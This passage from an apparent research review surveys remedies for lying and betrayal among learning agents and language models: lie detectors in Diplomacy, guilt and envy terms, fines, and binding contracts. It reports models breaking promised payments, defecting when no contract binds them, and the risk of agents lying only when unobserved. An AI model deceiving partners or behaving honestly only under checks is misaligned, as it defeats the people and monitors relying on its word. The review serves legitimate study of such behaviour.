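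CTRL-D's macro F1, calculated from these counts, is about 67%, almost the same as that of Pittaras's detector. A player could safely act on CTRL-D's warnings, but this might not be true of a detector with a similar score that made different kinds of errors.

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal it could analyse. Correcting its translations by hand raised recall only to 30%. On a larger collection of games that included Cicero, CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers confirmed 73% of those by checking the senders' orders. If 5% of the messages were lies, as in the human games, it would have caught about a fifth of them.

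Nobody trained a liar against CTRL-D in this study. To make CTRL-D less effective, a liar making offers would have to gain less from them, which would itself protect the recipient. But a liar could also deceive without making a specific proposal.

### Guilt and envy

Detecting betrayal leaves the original reward for it in place. Other researchers have changed the rewards for defecting, but mostly in games where agents cannot send messages, so their results apply to lying only by analogy.

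Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards. With two agents, i and j, agent i maximises

uᵢ = rᵢ − α max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where r is reward, α is the weight on envy and β the weight on guilt. In longer games, the agents compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Such an agent is no longer self-interested in the sense used here.

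*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) applies the same formula to the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that exploits a cooperator values the result at 5 − 5β, which is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation if β is above 0.4. If its partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating is better than defecting by

q(5β − 2) − (1 − q)(1 + 5α).

With β = 0.6 and no envy, this equals 2q − 1, so the agent benefits from cooperating only if its partner cooperates more than half the time. Guilt removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator, but not the fear of being exploited. Envy makes that fear worse, unless the agent can act on its envy by punishing.

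Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy in groups of five agents. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. Guilt worked well in this game, and two agents regularly did the cleaning, but envy did not help. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Envy worked better in this game, even when only one agent had it, because that agent fined the others for taking too much.

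Each fine took 1 point from the punisher and 50 from its target, while an apple was worth 1, so the group lost much of what it saved by harvesting carefully. The group could avoid this loss through guilt, but only when most agents had it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

Guilt could also discourage lying in the food game. In the two-item version without hunger, if Alice compared her total with Bob's at the end of each episode, she would do better by being honest than by always lying once β exceeded about 0.57. To make that comparison, she would have to know how much Bob had eaten.

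Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed the need for agents to see each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses that prediction to estimate others' rewards from what it observes them doing. In Cleanup, agents with inequity aversion produced more using these estimates than using the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In a version of Harvest, true rewards gave the highest total, but nearly all the extra went to one agent. The most productive settings often left an agent with almost nothing. The method assumes that agents find similar events similarly rewarding.

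Comparing rewards can backfire when agents are unequal from the start. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom always gets five extra years for an earlier conviction. If that prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the victim serves three. Because the victim is better off, the comparison assigns guilt to the victim and envy to the defector. Demir and colleagues instead compare each agent's reward with the range of rewards that agent has received so far. Cooperation then emerged faster in their unequal games.

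### Fines that pay the punisher

In Diplomacy, punishing a broken promise also hurt the punisher, so a learning agent might leave it to others. *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) solves this by giving the fine to the agent that imposes it. In each round, an agent chooses its own move and names a move to penalise in a randomly assigned partner. If the partner makes that move, the fine is taken from the partner's reward and added to the agent's. Unlike the fines in Harvest, these don't reduce the total reward.

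When fines were available, independent Q-learners learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma after about 500 rounds. In a public-goods game with 32, 64 or 128 agents, more than 90% came to cooperate. Without fines, cooperation was low and unstable.

However, an agent can also profit by fining cooperators. With 64 agents, about 50 cooperated and fined defection, but about ten cooperated and fined cooperation, and four defected while fining cooperation. When nearly everyone cooperates, fining cooperators is much more profitable than fining defectors, because hardly any defectors are left to fine. In the two-player game, where mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 point and the fine is 2, an agent that switches to fining its cooperative partner gets 3 points and leaves the partner with −1.

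Schmid and colleagues analyzed that game and found no stable equilibrium. They suggest that the agents nevertheless settled on cooperation because they explored less as training went on. If so, cooperation might not last among agents that kept exploring. A rule that allowed fines only for defection would prevent this abuse, but the designer would have to define defection in advance.

### Binding contracts

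A contract can specify that definition with the players' consent. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) lets agents agree to binding transfers of reward that depend on what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, they might agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator pays that partner x points. Cooperating then beats defecting by

q(x − 2) + (1 − q)(x − 1),

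which is positive for every q if x is more than 2. Such a contract removes both the temptation to exploit a partner and the fear of exploitation, so it does not depend on the partner already cooperating, as guilt does. Both players have reason to sign, because they expect 3 points each instead of 1. A selfish learner would then learn to cooperate by following its own reward.

Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues (2024) published a later version of this work as *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. According to *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some forms of contracting can rule out every equilibrium in which the group total is less than optimal, but may divide the optimal total unequally. For example, an agent that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer might charge its partner a signing fee of 1.9 points. The partner would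 get 1.1 points, slightly more than the 1 point from mutual defection, and the proposer would get 4.9.

The contracts in this early work were also simple, with agents negotiating only one number in a fixed agreement. Tewolde and colleagues instead had six language models write contracts and vote on them. They told every model to maximise its own points, and compared contracts with other ways to support cooperation in four social dilemmas. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

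| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners, with a detailed history | 0.23 | — |
| New partners, with a shorter history | 0.32 | — |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that can play for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts produced the highest average, but not for every model. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if every model had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Gemini must therefore have gained some of its income by leaving other models worse off.

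*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares contracts with promises that agents could break. Two players cross a small board and pay for each square with a chip of the right colour. Each starts with chips of mostly one colour, so they may agree to pay for some of each other's moves. Without a contract, the six language models tested missed an average of 32% of promised payments, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Players may have missed some of these payments because they had run out of chips.

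On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with a contract enforced by a program. When the contract was written in ordinary language and interpreted by another model, the rate was 46%. Players with these contracts made fewer additional trades, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed. On boards where one player could finish alone, program-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% but did not clearly raise the stronger player's.

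A contract against lying would still require detection, because someone must establish that a message was false before penalizing the sender. In the food game, a program that sees both grids could check this, but Bob could not tell a lie from a message distorted by hunger.

### Is each remedy a fix for one game?

Armstrong proposed training agents to betray each other and then training them not to. A reader objected that researchers could discourage betrayal only by changing the game, the rewards or the learning algorithm. Machine-learning researchers might dismiss changes to the game or rewards as close to cheating on the test, and changes to the algorithm as deliberately damaging the learner so that it can't find the best policy. They might also see any success as a trivial solution to one toy problem.

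The objector suggested giving agents in the food game less reward for taking longer. In the two-item version, Alice eats slightly less per round when she lies, so scoring her by food per round instead of per episode would make honesty the better policy. This one-line change would work only because lying slows this game down, and it would not help against a lie that took no extra time.

The remedies researchers have tried fit the objector's three categories. Contracts and fines change the game, guilt and the detector penalty change the rewards, and LOLA changes the learning algorithm. But some may be narrower than others, and the best way to find out is to see how they perform in other settings.

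The detector penalty failed even in the game Pittaras designed it for. CTRL-D still worked on new Diplomacy games, though less precisely, and it would need a new value function to work in another game. Inequity aversion has helped in several games, but the designer has to understand the game first, because whether guilt or envy is useful depends on the dilemma. Schmid and colleagues' fines worked in a few simple games where the program could identify every move with certainty.

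Contracts have the strongest record. They helped both learning agents and language models, in abstract dilemmas and on a board where players had to plan a route. But in Stag Hunt, a game where two players do best by coordinating on the riskier option, contracts were the only arrangement that did not solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

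This is a good answer to the objection that each remedy works in only one toy game, but it falls short of what Armstrong wanted. In CoopEval, most of the models that cooperated under contracts defected almost every time without them. The contracts had changed which action was most rewarding, and the models responded. Contracts and fines give a selfish agent no reason to avoid betrayal that nobody would notice or punish.

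Researchers could test for hidden betrayal in the food game by training Alice with fines for false directions, but checking only messages that carry a visible mark. If she told the truth in marked messages and lied in the others, she would have learned when lying was safe. If she was honest in both, they could then test her in a different game with no checks.
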